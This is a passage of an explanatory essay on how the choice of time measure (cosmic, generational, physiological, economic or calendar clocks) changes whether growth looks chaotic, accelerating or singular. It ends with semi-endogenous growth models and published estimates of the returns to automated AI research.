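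Cornish recounts in *The Mixmaster Universe is Unambiguously Chaotic* that early researchers studied the model through simplified step-by-step rules, and that computer studies of the full equations in the late 1980s found an exponent of zero. Either the simplified rules had lost some regularity of the full model, or the exponent was zero only for certain choices of time. *Non-integrability of the mixmaster universe* averaged over 1,000 random histories and also found that the exponent tended to zero. But *Classical and Quantum Features of the Mixmaster Singularity* (2007) reports a calculation in which the same history had a zero exponent when measured by two clocks, including Misner's, and a non-zero exponent when measured by another.

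Two of the step-by-step rules show how this can happen. Each describes the state of the universe by a single number. The Farey map subtracts 1 from any number that is at least 1. For a smaller number, it takes the reciprocal (1 divided by the number) and subtracts 1. The Gauss map takes the reciprocal and drops the whole-number part in a single step. From 0.27, the Farey map goes to 2.704, then 1.704, then 0.704, while the Gauss map reaches 0.704 in one step. From 0.0011, the Farey map takes 909 steps to reach the number that the Gauss map reaches in one. One tick of the Gauss map thus covers a whole run of similar swings.

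The exponent is π²/(6 ln 2), or about 2.37, per Gauss step. Very long runs are rare, but they are so long that the average number of Farey steps per Gauss step is infinite, so the exponent per Farey step is zero. With either count, neighbouring histories pass through the same states and separate by the same amounts at the end of each run.

*The mixmaster universe is chaotic* looks for chaos in the pattern of paths the universe can take, instead of using the Lyapunov exponent. Among these paths it finds a fractal, a set with detail at every scale. Changing the clock changes how fast the universe moves along a path but not the path itself, so the fractal is evidence of chaos whichever clock is used. The paper concludes that Lyapunov exponents are unreliable indicators of chaos in general relativity.

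In 2003, Motter, in *Relativistic chaos is coordinate invariant*, came to the exponent's defence. If a new clock advances on average by m units for each unit of the old clock, the exponent becomes h/m. Its value changes but its sign does not, as long as m is finite and greater than zero. Motter's proof also requires that:

- the laws of the system do not depend on the date;
- its states stay within a bounded region;
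- the shares of time it spends in different parts of that region add up to a finite total;
- the clock can run for ever.

A clock that reads u = e^t makes the exponent zero, because a separation that grows as e^(ht) grows only as uʰ. But by that clock the system's laws change over time, so the exponent is no longer a valid test of chaos. In the mixmaster universe, the states of the Farey map are unbounded, and if a change of variable makes them bounded, the shares of time no longer add up to a finite total. Cosmic time also breaks the conditions because it ends at the singularity. Motter adds that the model contains sets of histories that meet all four conditions, and that these have positive exponents by every clock that preserves the conditions. This result doesn't cover typical histories, so it supports the fractal evidence but doesn't replace it.

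The question is not fully settled. *Relativistic invariance of Lyapunov exponents in bounded and unbounded systems* (2009) extends the result to unbounded histories and to observers with horizons. *The Information Geometry of Chaos* (2016) maintains that a system can be chaotic for an accelerating observer but not for one moving steadily. Motter (2010), in *(Non)Invariance of dynamical quantities for orbit equivalent flows*, called the conditions for a clock-independent test "debatable". The more recent *Semiclassical Mixmaster Universe* (2025) calculates both exponents and fractal dimensions, and finds smaller exponents in models with quantum corrections than in the classical one. It concludes that chaos is reduced "at least by this measure". This comparison is meaningful only if all the models use the same clock, because changing the clock could make any positive exponent smaller.

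### Solid or fluid

The mixmaster dispute would have been shorter if everyone had always stated the clock. In the study of how materials flow, the standard practice is to build the comparison into the quantity itself. Reiner, in *The Deborah Number*, an after-dinner talk that Physics Today printed in 1964, takes the name from the prophetess Deborah, who sang that the mountains flowed before the Lord. Reiner's explanation is that people don't live long enough to see mountains flow, whereas God has unlimited time to watch. He defines

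Deborah number = time of relaxation / time of observation

The relaxation time is roughly how long stress takes to fade in a material held in a new shape. A material is solid for practical purposes when its Deborah number is large, and it flows when the number is small. Suppose a lump of putty has a relaxation time of one second. If it hits the floor and stays in contact for five thousandths of a second, its Deborah number is 200, and it bounces. If it lies on a table for an hour, the number is about 0.0003, and it spreads into a puddle. For a concrete bridge, Reiner suggests using the number of years the bridge has to last as the observation time.

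Whether putty is a solid therefore has no answer until someone specifies a second timescale. Once both are specified, the Deborah number is fixed, and it is the same whether both times are measured in minutes or seconds. Reiner uses a story about two theology students to show why the timescales must not be mixed up. One says that for God a thousand years are like a minute and a thousand dollars like a cent. When the other decides to pray for a cent, his friend warns him that God will answer "Wait a minute", which would mean a thousand years.

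### What a fast mind does not share with a moving clock

Time dilation between moving observers is reciprocal, unlike the difference between a fast mind and a slow one. On the outward journey, each twin sends a pulse every year by their own clock but receives the other's pulses two years apart. The growing distance between them accounts for nine months of that interval. The other 15 months correspond to one year on the sender's clock, so each twin calculates that the other's clock runs at 80 percent of the rate of their own. They can both be right because they disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The situation stays symmetrical until one twin turns around.

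Fast and slow minds, by contrast, agree about which of them is faster. If one mind runs ten times as fast as another in the same room, both can count ten of its thoughts to one of the other's. GPS clocks are similar in that an astronaut on a satellite would agree with people on the ground that the satellite's clock gains 38 microseconds a day. But relativity changes the rate of everything on board, including the astronaut's pulse and thoughts, so the astronaut can't detect the gain without some contact with the outside. The fast mind can detect its own speed just by looking at a clock in the room, because the second hand takes ten subjective minutes to go round.

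## How biology chooses a clock

Fruit flies can go through about 25 generations in a year, while elephants take about 25 years to go through one. If both species become larger, which one is evolving faster may depend on whether we count years or generations. Biologists use both clocks, and for some purposes they count heartbeats or accumulated warmth instead. They have also found that how fast a change appears to be depends heavily on the length of time over which they measure it.

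### Darwins and haldanes

In 1949, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin as a unit for the speed at which a trait evolves. It measures proportional change per million years. If the average value of a trait goes from x₁ to x₂ in t million years, then

rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. At one darwin, a growing trait becomes about 2.7 times as large in a million years. In 1993, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich introduced a second unit, the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations per generation. The standard deviation, s, is a measure of how much the members of a population differ from their average. If the change takes g generations, then

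rate in haldanes = (x₂ − x₁) / (s·g)

Suppose the average leg length of an island's lizards increases from 50 to 51 millimetres in 100 years. The standard deviation is 2 millimetres, and a generation lasts two years. The natural logarithm of 51/50 is 0.0198, and 100 years is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is 198 darwins. The average has also increased by half a standard deviation in 50 generations, which is a rate of 0.01 haldanes.

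A fly and an elephant can evolve at the same rate in haldanes and at very different rates in darwins. If the average length of each species increases by 0.01 standard deviations per generation for 100 generations, and one standard deviation is 4 percent of the average length, both species end up 4 percent longer. The flies take four years, a rate of about 9,800 darwins, and the elephants take 2,500 years, a rate of about 16 darwins. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, prefers haldanes because natural selection works from one generation to the next, as recursive self-improvement would work from one AI system to its successor.

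The two units also measure the amount of change differently. If lizards evolve to be 2 percent longer without changing shape, they become about 6 percent heavier, so their rate in darwins is about three times as high for weight as for length. But relative to the average, individuals also differ about three times as much in weight as in length, so the rate in haldanes is roughly the same for both. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues consider haldanes more relevant to how far genetics limits evolution (*Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, 2021).

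### Why short intervals give high rates

In a 1983 study, Gingerich collected 521 rates of evolution from laboratory experiments, from populations that had colonised new places, and from the fossil record. The intervals over which researchers had measured these rates spanned seven orders of magnitude, as Harmon and colleagues recount, and the highest rates came from the shortest intervals. Later collections confirmed the pattern, and biologists have also found it in the rates at which DNA changes and new species form.

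Harmon and colleagues doubt that accelerating evolution explains the pattern, even though many of the short intervals are recent. They argue that human influence and growing biodiversity would not speed up evolution everywhere to the same extent, and that the pattern also appears in fossil data alone, where a short interval may lie millions of years in the past.

Calculating rates over different lengths of time can produce the same pattern without any acceleration. Suppose someone's weight goes up and down by about a kilogram with meals and exercise. Two weighings a day apart might differ by one kilogram, a rate of 365 kilograms per year. Two weighings ten years apart might also differ by one kilogram, a rate of 0.1 kilograms per year. The second rate is 3,650 times lower, although the person's weight fluctuated in the same way throughout.

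How quickly the measured rate falls depends on how change accumulates. If the change over an interval t is proportional to tᵇ, the rate is proportional to tᵇ⁻¹, because dividing by t lowers the exponent by one. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a value by the same factor, the rate is a straight line with slope b − 1. The table shows three processes that all typically change by one unit in a year.

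| Process | Rate over 1 year | Rate over 100 years | Rate over 10,000 years | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change in one direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random walk | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1/2 |
| Fluctuation within fixed limits, or measurement error alone | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −1 |

In a random walk, each year's step is equally likely to go up or down. Many steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the start grows only as the square root of the time, to 10 units after 100 years. In the last row, the typical difference between two measurements is one unit, however far apart in time they are. None of the three processes speeds up or slows down, yet two of them seem faster when measured over short intervals.

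### How much of the pattern is an artefact

Gingerich himself attributed the falling rates partly to comparing a narrow range of changes over a vast range of intervals. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould went further in 1984 and called the pattern a "psychological and mathematical artifact". According to Harmon and colleagues, he mainly argued that palaeontologists calculate rates only for fossils similar enough to compare, so the largest changes over long intervals never enter the data. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) gives the example that researchers compare the body lengths of two dinosaurs but not those of a dinosaur and a tree. Over short intervals the bias runs the other way, because researchers study cases where they expect to see some change.

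Harmon and colleagues divide the possible causes into errors in the data and mistaken assumptions about how evolution works. Measurement errors make species look more different than they are, and this matters most over short intervals, when there is little real change to outweigh the error. Mistaken assumptions can have the same effect even when the data are perfect. For example, evolution may happen in bursts, so some short intervals consist almost entirely of rapid change while long ones also include quiet periods. Two recently separated populations may also differ by harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. Researchers who count these as lasting changes will overestimate the long-term rate.

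O'Meara and Beaulieu put most of the weight on error. They describe the measured rate as a sum of three parts,

rate = h/t + m·t + b

where b is a constant rate, m·t is a part that changes steadily with the length of the interval, and h/t is an error of constant size divided by that length. In five collections of real data, the h/t part accounted for much of the rate over short intervals. The researchers then separated the changes from their intervals, shuffled the changes, and calculated new rates. A change that had taken a summer in water fleas might now be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. In the largest collection, with 5,886 measurements of body size, the formula explained 86.9 percent of the variation in the real rates when fitted to the real data. When fitted to shuffled data, it still explained 85.6 percent on average.

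This is strong evidence that the amount of change in these data has little to do with the length of the interval, but weaker evidence that the changes are errors. A trait that really fluctuates within limits would give much the same result, because shuffling has little effect when change and interval length are barely related to begin with. O'Meara and Beaulieu estimate that body-size rates measured over the same interval typically vary by 59 percent of their average, but they acknowledge that this estimate doesn't separate measurement error from natural variation.

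De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, recommend plotting the amount of change, rather than the rate, against time. They reanalysed six datasets in which rates all fall as the interval gets longer, and found that the amount of change behaved quite differently across them. For vertebrate body size, the slope of rate against interval was −1.02, and change accumulated only over the longest intervals. For fossil groups of plants and animals, the slope was −0.24, so diversity built up over time.

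Another of the collections works as a check on the method. It consists mainly of measurements of harvested fish, all made within a single generation, so it can't show evolution between generations. The changes may reflect growing conditions, for example, or the removal of certain fish. But the rates still fall as the interval grows, with a slope of −0.83 that is statistically indistinguishable from −1.

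De Lisle and Svensson also calculate that the spread of the intervals alone explains 99.5 percent of the variation among the six collections in how rates relate to time. But this figure rests on only six data points, and it drops to 39 percent without the body-size collection.

Some biologists still infer evolutionary processes from the slopes. Hansen, in *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), reports a slope of −1 in series of fossils, which means changes over a hundred years are as large as changes over a hundred thousand. Over longer periods, the slope shifts towards the −1/2 of a random walk. Hansen also suggests that it may be near 0 over a few generations. De Lisle and Svensson fitted three slopes to the body-size data and found −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, but a line with seven bends fitted better than one with two. They therefore reject Hansen's proposal, although their middle slope is still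 the steepest, as he would expect. Reijenga and Close, in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, find that gaps in the fossil record can explain why fossil groups seem to diversify more slowly when measured over longer periods.

The falling rates are therefore poor evidence that evolution is accelerating. For body size, they do reflect the fact that most short-term changes don't accumulate. Harmon and colleagues warn that anyone who ignores the pattern will "confuse the young with the fast", because young groups of species have had only short intervals in which to change.

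One solution is to choose a unit that suits the process. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* recommends measuring long-term evolution by the variance of change (the average squared change) per unit of time. The random walk in the table then has the same rate over every interval, since 10²/100 and 100²/10,000 both equal 1. But by this measure steady change appears to speed up, from a rate of 1 over one year to 100 over a hundred years. No single unit gives a constant rate for every constant process, so biologists need some idea of how a trait changes before they can say how fast it changes.

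### Clocks inside the body

Generations are one biological alternative to the calendar, and the body provides others. In 1981, the physiologists Stan Lindstedt and William Calder developed the idea of physiological time, which runs faster in small animals than in large ones. Many durations in a mammal's life, such as a heartbeat, a breath and the lifespan, grow roughly in proportion to the fourth root of body mass, a pattern biologists call quarter-power scaling.

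A 4,000-kilogram elephant is 160,000 times as heavy as a 25-gram mouse, and the fourth root of 160,000 is 20. In round figures, the elephant's heart beats at one-twentieth the rate of the mouse's (30 times a minute rather than 600), and the elephant lives 20 times as long (60 years rather than three). Each heart beats about 950 million times, so the two animals live equally long when time is measured in heartbeats.

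The rule is only approximate. A person whose heart beats 70 times a minute for 80 years has 2.9 billion heartbeats, and some bats lighter than a mouse live for more than 30 years. Even where the rule holds, calendar time still matters. A three-month winter takes up a twelfth of a mouse's life and a 240th of an elephant's, and the mouse has to find food or shelter for all three months.

For insects and plants, warmth often makes a better clock than the calendar. Their development speeds up as the temperature rises, so farmers and ecologists measure it in degree-days, which they count by adding up the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds a threshold. An insect that needs 200 degree-days above a threshold of 10 °C to mature takes 20 days at 20 °C and 40 days at 15 °C. It develops twice as fast per day at the higher temperature, but at the same rate per degree-day.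 The method fails in extreme heat, when further warming slows development or kills the insect.

Biologists face a similar choice when they use DNA to date the past. The molecular clock is the idea that differences between the DNA of two species accumulate at a steady rate, so the number of differences indicates how long ago the species separated. But this rate, measured per year, often depends on generation time. In *Estimates of the Mutation Rate per Year*, Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2025) used direct estimates of the mutation rate in 133 species whose cells have a nucleus. They found that species with shorter generations strongly tend to have more mutations per year.

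The effect can lead to wrong dates. Suppose researchers set the clock by a species that accumulates ten mutations per million years in some stretch of DNA, then apply it to a species with longer generations that accumulates only two. Twenty mutations in the second species represent ten million years, but the researchers would conclude that only two million had passed. Measuring time in generations instead of years would remove the error if every species had the same number of mutations per generation. Even a strong correlation between generation length and mutation rate doesn't guarantee that, so neither years nor generations necessarily give a perfectly steady clock.

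### How fast animals see

In an 1860 lecture, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer asked what the world would be like for people who lived a thousand times faster. He imagined that their pulse, senses and whole course of life would speed up together. An 80-year life would last 29 calendar days, so someone born in winter might know about summer only from others. In subjective time, the Sun would take about 500 days to cross the sky, and a bullet flying at 800 metres per second would seem to move at a slow walking pace.

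Von Baer also imagined people who lived a thousand times slower. They would live for 80,000 years, and a day and night would seem to last 86 seconds. Plants would seem to shoot out of the ground. Unlike the midnight doubling, the people would notice these changes, because their speed would change relative to the Sun, the bullets and the plants.

Real animals also differ in how finely they divide time, though by much less. Biologists often measure this by the critical flicker fusion frequency, the lowest frequency at which a flashing light looks steady. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) compiled published values for 34 vertebrates. Some came from experiments in which animals learned to respond to flicker, and others from recordings of the retina's electrical response. Some of the values follow.

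| Species | Flicker fusion frequency (flashes per second) | Body mass | Usual light |
|---|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 71 g | Dim |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 354 kg | Bright |
| Brown rat | 39 | 237 g | Dim |
| Human | 60 | 67 kg | Bright |
| American red squirrel | 60 | 215 g | Bright |
| Dog | 80 | 14 kg | Bright |
| Pigeon | 100 | 315 g | Bright |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 216 g | Bright |

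The frequency tended to be higher in small animals, in animals that use more energy per gram of body weight, and in those that live in bright light. Light made the largest difference, about 41 flashes per second between dim and bright surroundings. A tenfold increase in energy use per gram went with an increase of about 13, and an extra 10 kilograms of body mass with a decrease of only 2. Healy and colleagues suggest that fast vision uses energy, and that a large animal gains little from it because its body can't turn quickly enough to use the information. *The speed of sight* adds that slower vision may help in dim light, since the eye can collect light for longer.

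Together, these factors explained 79 percent of the variation between species, but they predict some species poorly. The eel and the leatherback turtle have almost the same flicker fusion frequency, although the turtle is about 5,000 times as heavy. The two squirrels weigh the same, but the red squirrel's frequency is half the other's, even though it uses more than twice as much energy per gram.

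Flicker fusion measures how finely the visual system can separate events, so a pigeon's higher threshold doesn't show that time passes more slowly for a pigeon than for a person. A film shot at 120 frames per second doesn't record a longer minute than one shot at 60. If felt duration did follow flicker fusion exactly, an hour would seem as long to a pigeon as 100 minutes do to us, and as short to an eel as 14 minutes. The recordings from the retina are even weaker evidence of felt duration, because they don't show what the animal noticed.

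Healy and colleagues mention evidence that temporal resolution affects how people perceive the passage of time, particularly when they follow fast-moving objects. However, *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception* points out that time can also seem to pass faster or slower depending on a person's emotions, attention and task. It describes the current view that the brain has no single central clock, and that different areas keep time in their own ways. Higher temporal resolution in vision therefore doesn't necessarily make every other kind of experience seem proportionally longer.

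Animals can also speed up their vision separately from the rest of the body. Swordfish, for example, heat the tissue around their eyes, which raises their flicker fusion frequency. The tiger beetle runs too fast for its own eyes and has to stop repeatedly during a chase to find its prey again. Both hunters depend on how fast they see relative to how fast they and their prey move. Von Baer's people don't have the beetle's problem, because he sped up their senses and bodies by the same factor.

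### Matching the clock to the question

Biologists largely follow a sensible rule that these cases support: they measure each process by the clock that drives it, and compare rates only over similar intervals. They count generations for natural selection and degree-days for insect growth. Calendar time is still necessary to judge whether one process can keep up with another. If a warming climate requires a species to change by one standard deviation within a century, the flies, evolving at 0.01 haldanes, would take four years. The elephants, evolving at the same rate in haldanes, would take 2,500 years.

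Measuring rates over equal intervals can change the answer to a practical question. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study that averaged bird extinction rates over successive 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. Tree-ring researchers similarly take cores that cover about the same number of years, rather than longer cores for older wood.

Comparisons between biology and human culture, or between AI doubling times fitted to periods of different lengths, need the same care. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 rates of cultural change, which average 4,709 darwins, with 503 biological rates, which average 3,187. Culture appears to change about one and a half times as fast. But if the amount of change did not depend on the length of the interval, measuring culture over intervals a third shorter would be enough to produce that difference.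 The paper warns that the dependence of rates on intervals complicates the comparison.

When dates are uncertain, researchers can test whether their conclusion depends on them. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* does this for the origin of animals, which one proposed timescale places more than 700 million years ago and another only 565 million. The estimated rates depend on the timescale, but on all three that the researchers tried, the evolution of animal bodies was fastest close to the start of the Cambrian period, about 539 million years ago, and then slowed sharply.

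## What stays the same when the clock is changed

A universe can count as chaotic by one clock and not by another. Flies can evolve 625 times as fast as elephants per year but no faster per generation. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, has a general test for which statements depend on choices such as which clock to use.

### A test for statements with numbers

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, compares two statements about the Sun. The first is that its mass is greater than a million, with no unit given. This is true in kilograms but false if the unit is the Sun's own mass. The second is that the Sun's mass is at least ten times the Earth's, which is true in any unit. Suppes concludes that a statement containing numbers is empirically meaningful only if no permitted change of the numbers can change whether it is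 true.

The permitted changes depend on the quantity. Narens (1981) describes the three most widely used types of scale. On a ratio scale, such as mass, people may multiply all the numbers by the same positive factor, as when they convert pounds to grams. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, they may also add a constant. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, they may apply any increasing function, because the numbers only give the order. The claim that diamond (hardness 10) is ten times as hard as talc (hardness 1) fails the test, because such a function can change the ratio.

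These rules reflect what people can do with the objects. They can compare two masses on a balance and add masses by putting two objects in the same pan. Suppes points out that any two sets of numbers that fit all such comparisons and additions differ only by a constant factor. Scratching one mineral with another shows only which is harder. Time is like hardness if we know only the order of events, and more like mass if we can also compare durations. Poincaré and van Fraassen observed that nobody can lay two successive hours side by side, so we can't use the test alone to decide which changes of clock to permit.

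Calling statements that fail the test "meaningless" also creates a logical problem. "The Sun's mass is 4" and "the Sun's mass is not 4" both fail, yet "the Sun's mass is either 4 or not 4" is true in every unit. Suppes therefore explores a logic in which a statement can be true, false or meaningless. Dzhafarov's simpler remedy is to spell out whatever in a statement depends on the measurement, which can make any unambiguous statement pass. For example, we can say that the Sun has more than a million times the mass of a particular metal weight. On this view, a statement that fails is usually incomplete. "This quantity grows exponentially" is incomplete in the same way, and adding "by the calendar" completes it.

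### What a new clock can and cannot alter

Suppose we replace a clock's reading t with s = g(t), where g is any smooth function that always increases. The new clock advances g′ units for every unit of the old one, so every rate measured by the new clock is the old rate divided by g′.

Suppose a town's population is growing by 2 percent a year and its number of cars by 6 percent. On a clock that currently advances four units a year, the population grows by about 0.5 percent per unit and the number of cars by about 1.5 percent. The number of cars is still growing three times as fast, because the same g′ divides both rates. But changing the clock can reverse a comparison between growth rates at two dates. If the number of cars grew by only 3 percent last year, its growth has sped up by the calendar. If the new clock advanced one unit last year and four this year, growth on that clock has slowed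 from 3 percent per unit to about 1.5.

| Statement | True or false in every unit of time? | True or false by every increasing clock? |
|---|---|---|
| One event came before another | Yes | Yes |
| The quantity doubled between two events | Yes | Yes |
| At this moment, one quantity is growing three times as fast as another | Yes | Yes |
| The quantity is growing by 5 percent per unit of time | No | No |
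| The quantity is growing faster now than before | Yes | No |
| Growth is exponential | Yes | No |
| The growth formula reaches infinity at a finite date | Yes | No |

The third row applies only when both quantities use the same clock, so it doesn't apply to rates in haldanes, which measure each species' change per generation of that species.

### From a singularity to steady growth

The last row of the table may be the most surprising, since a finite-time singularity sounds like something no clock could remove. Consider a quantity x that starts at 1 and follows the hyperbolic equation

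dx/dt = x²

The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Now time the same history by a second clock, s, that runs at rate x. When x is 2, for example, s advances two units for every unit of t. Dividing the old rate by x gives

dx/ds = x²/x = x

This is plain exponential growth, with the solution x = eˢ.

| Size x | Reading of the first clock, t | Reading of the second clock, s |
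|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.969 | 3.47 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 6.93 |

The second clock shows the natural logarithm of x, much as Misner's cosmic clock shows the logarithm of the size of the universe. Every doubling of x therefore takes 0.69 units on the second clock, and x is finite at every reading. The second clock fits infinitely many units into the last moments before t = 1, but the same events happen in the same order on both clocks. For example, x still reaches 32 before 1,024.

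A third clock that runs at rate x² makes the growth linear, since dx/du = 1 and so x = 1 + u. The same history can therefore show linear, exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on which of the three clocks is used.

Changing the clock can also make exponential growth appear to reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose a savings account pays a fixed rate of interest, and let x be the number of times the original deposit it now contains. A clock that reads 1 − 1/x shows 0.5 when the money has doubled and 0.75 when it has doubled again. The balance approaches infinity as the reading approaches 1. This wouldn't excite a saver, because hardly anything else happens at a steady rate when measured by such a clock.

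### The case for calendar time

Atomic vibrations, planetary orbits, chemical reactions at a given temperature and human lifespans are among the many things that stay roughly in step with the calendar and with one another. Relativistic differences near the Earth, such as the 38 microseconds a day that GPS satellite clocks gain, are far too small to noticeably change the shape of a growth curve.

Switching from one of these clocks to another changes only the unit and perhaps the starting point, so the new time is s = a·t + b, where t is the old time and a is greater than zero. An exponential growth rate k becomes k/a, which is still constant, and a singularity at date t* moves to a·t* + b, which is still finite. Growth that accelerates by one of these clocks accelerates by all of them. Calendar time therefore represents a large family of processes that all give the same shape of growth when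 used as clocks.

The clock that turned the singularity into steady growth does not belong to any such family. If t is in years, that clock runs a thousand times as fast as the calendar when x reaches 1,000. A kettle that boiled in four of its minutes when x was 1 now takes 4,000. Measured by this clock, planets, caesium atoms and human hearts have all slowed by the same factor. Physicists could use it to describe the world, but they would have to write x into every law, and Poincaré thought a good measure of time should avoid that kind of complication.

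This is a strong defence of calendar time for judging shapes. Nobody chose to make atoms and planets keep in step, so a statement that growth accelerates by the calendar describes a real relation between that growth and many other processes. It also matters in practice, because people live and respond to events in calendar time. But the defence doesn't show that the calendar drives every process. An insect's development depends on temperature, so a curve of its growth against the date may bend only because the weather warms in spring.

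### Economic time

In 1946, the economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell timed the American economy by its booms and recessions instead of by the calendar. They divided each expansion and each contraction into four parts, however long it lasted. The expansion that began in March 1919 took ten months, and the one that began in July 1924 took 27, so by their clock the economy moved 2.7 times as fast in the first as in the second. The economist Tjalling Koopmans dismissed their work as "measurement without theory", and most later economists went back to months and quarters.

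Stock (1987), in *Measuring Business Cycle Time*, turned the idea into a statistical model. In this model, the economy follows fixed laws in economic time, s = g(t), while statisticians record it by the calendar. The economic time that passes in a calendar year is

Δg = exp(c·z) / average of exp(c·z) over all years

Here z stands for conditions in the previous year, such as the interest rate, and c is a number estimated from the data. If c is zero, economic time and calendar time are the same. If c is positive, more economic time passes after a year with a high z. Dividing by the average makes an economic year as long as a calendar year on average. Without this step, the data could not determine both c and the unit of economic time, because doubling the speed of the whole clock would only change the unit, like counting in quarters instead of years.

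Stock applied the model to American income, money, inflation and short-term interest rates from 1869 to 1975. The business cycle had only a small effect on the speed of economic time, and that effect faded once the speed could also depend on the previous year's interest rate and economic growth. Those two variables mattered more. Economic time ran faster when interest rates were high and growth was strong. With both included, Stock could reject, at the 1 percent significance level, the hypothesis that the economy runs on calendar time.

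Unlike the savings clock, the model's clock can't be adjusted to fit each year's figures, because z has to be known before the year begins. But the evidence for a single economic clock is limited. When Stock estimated a separate clock for each variable, the clocks differed, and he considered it premature to speculate about a single one. Calendar time is a better candidate for a common standard because so many processes share it.

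Other economists have used special clocks for narrower purposes. Stock mentions that Peter Clark measured time in the cotton market by the flow of information to traders, which could explain why extreme price changes were so common. Robert Flood and Peter Garber studied the German hyperinflation with monthly data before 1923 and weekly data from then on, arguing that people decide what to do with their money more often when prices rise quickly.

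### Returns to research

Forecasters who want to know whether AI could speed up its own development also use a quantity that needs no clock. It comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory, progress comes from research, but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. Write A for the level of technology and S for the number of researchers. Then

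growth rate of A = δ · S^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. With λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve only 71 percent of the earlier growth rate once A has doubled.

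Suppose the number of researchers grows steadily, and A settles into steady growth too. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

This ratio is called the returns to research. It compares two growth rates at the same moment, so it has the same value by every clock. In the example it is 1.6, so A doubles 1.6 times each time the number of researchers doubles.

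Now let AI do all the research. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, the number of AI researchers is S = C·A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

With C fixed, if λ/β is above 1, the exponent λ − β is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. Better software adds more than enough researchers to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ/β equals 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If λ/β is below 1, A keeps growing but its growth rate falls. This is the same equation as dA/dt = k·Aʳ with r = 1 + λ − β, so λ/β above 1 also gives hyperbolic growth.

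The ratio is the same whichever clock is used, but whether progress accelerates depends on the clock. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 81 percent as much calendar time as the one before, so progress accelerates in calendar time. But because twice as many AI researchers are at work, each doubling takes 1.62 times as many hours of research as the one before, so progress slows when measured in research hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise notes that each further improvement requires more research effort than the last, even though its model allows an explosion.

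The ratio also doesn't determine how sharply progress accelerates. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.25, the returns are again 1.6, but each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before, rather than 81 percent. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula reaches its singularity in about five years, compared with 2.7 years in the first case.

### Estimates of the returns

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report the main estimates of the returns for AI software, which Ho and Whitfill obtained from historical data. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the returns stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back. They warn that the uncertainty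 is substantial and that the finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

AI software looks unusual in this respect. For technology in the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives returns of only about 0.3. Progress can still be fast with low returns if something else multiplies the number of researchers. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows rapidly and produces more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade.

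Several papers change the condition itself. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running AI systems, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the condition depends on how well AI labour can replace computing power. If labour is a poor substitute, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves. In an intermediate case, research depends on computing power with weight γ and on labour with weight 1 − γ, and an explosion requires (λ/β)(1 − γ) to exceed 1. If Ho and Whitfill's values describe the returns to both inputs together, the lowest, 1.2, would no longer meet this condition once γ passed about 17 percent, while the highest, 1.9, would meet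 it up to about 47 percent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the returns into efficiency returns and capability returns, each of which has to exceed 1. The condition is easier to meet in the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Research sectors speed one another up, and higher economic output pays for more research, so the combined feedback can overcome diminishing returns. Their simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

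The estimates support taking acceleration seriously, but they can't establish that it will happen. They come from a period in which people did most of the research, and returns that are above 1 now may fall as software improves. A 2026 research note from METR describes the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in its model, and calls its choice of values for the model "very loose". The note nonetheless says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. To estimate the returns better, Chan and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

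## What changes when the scale for intelligence is changed

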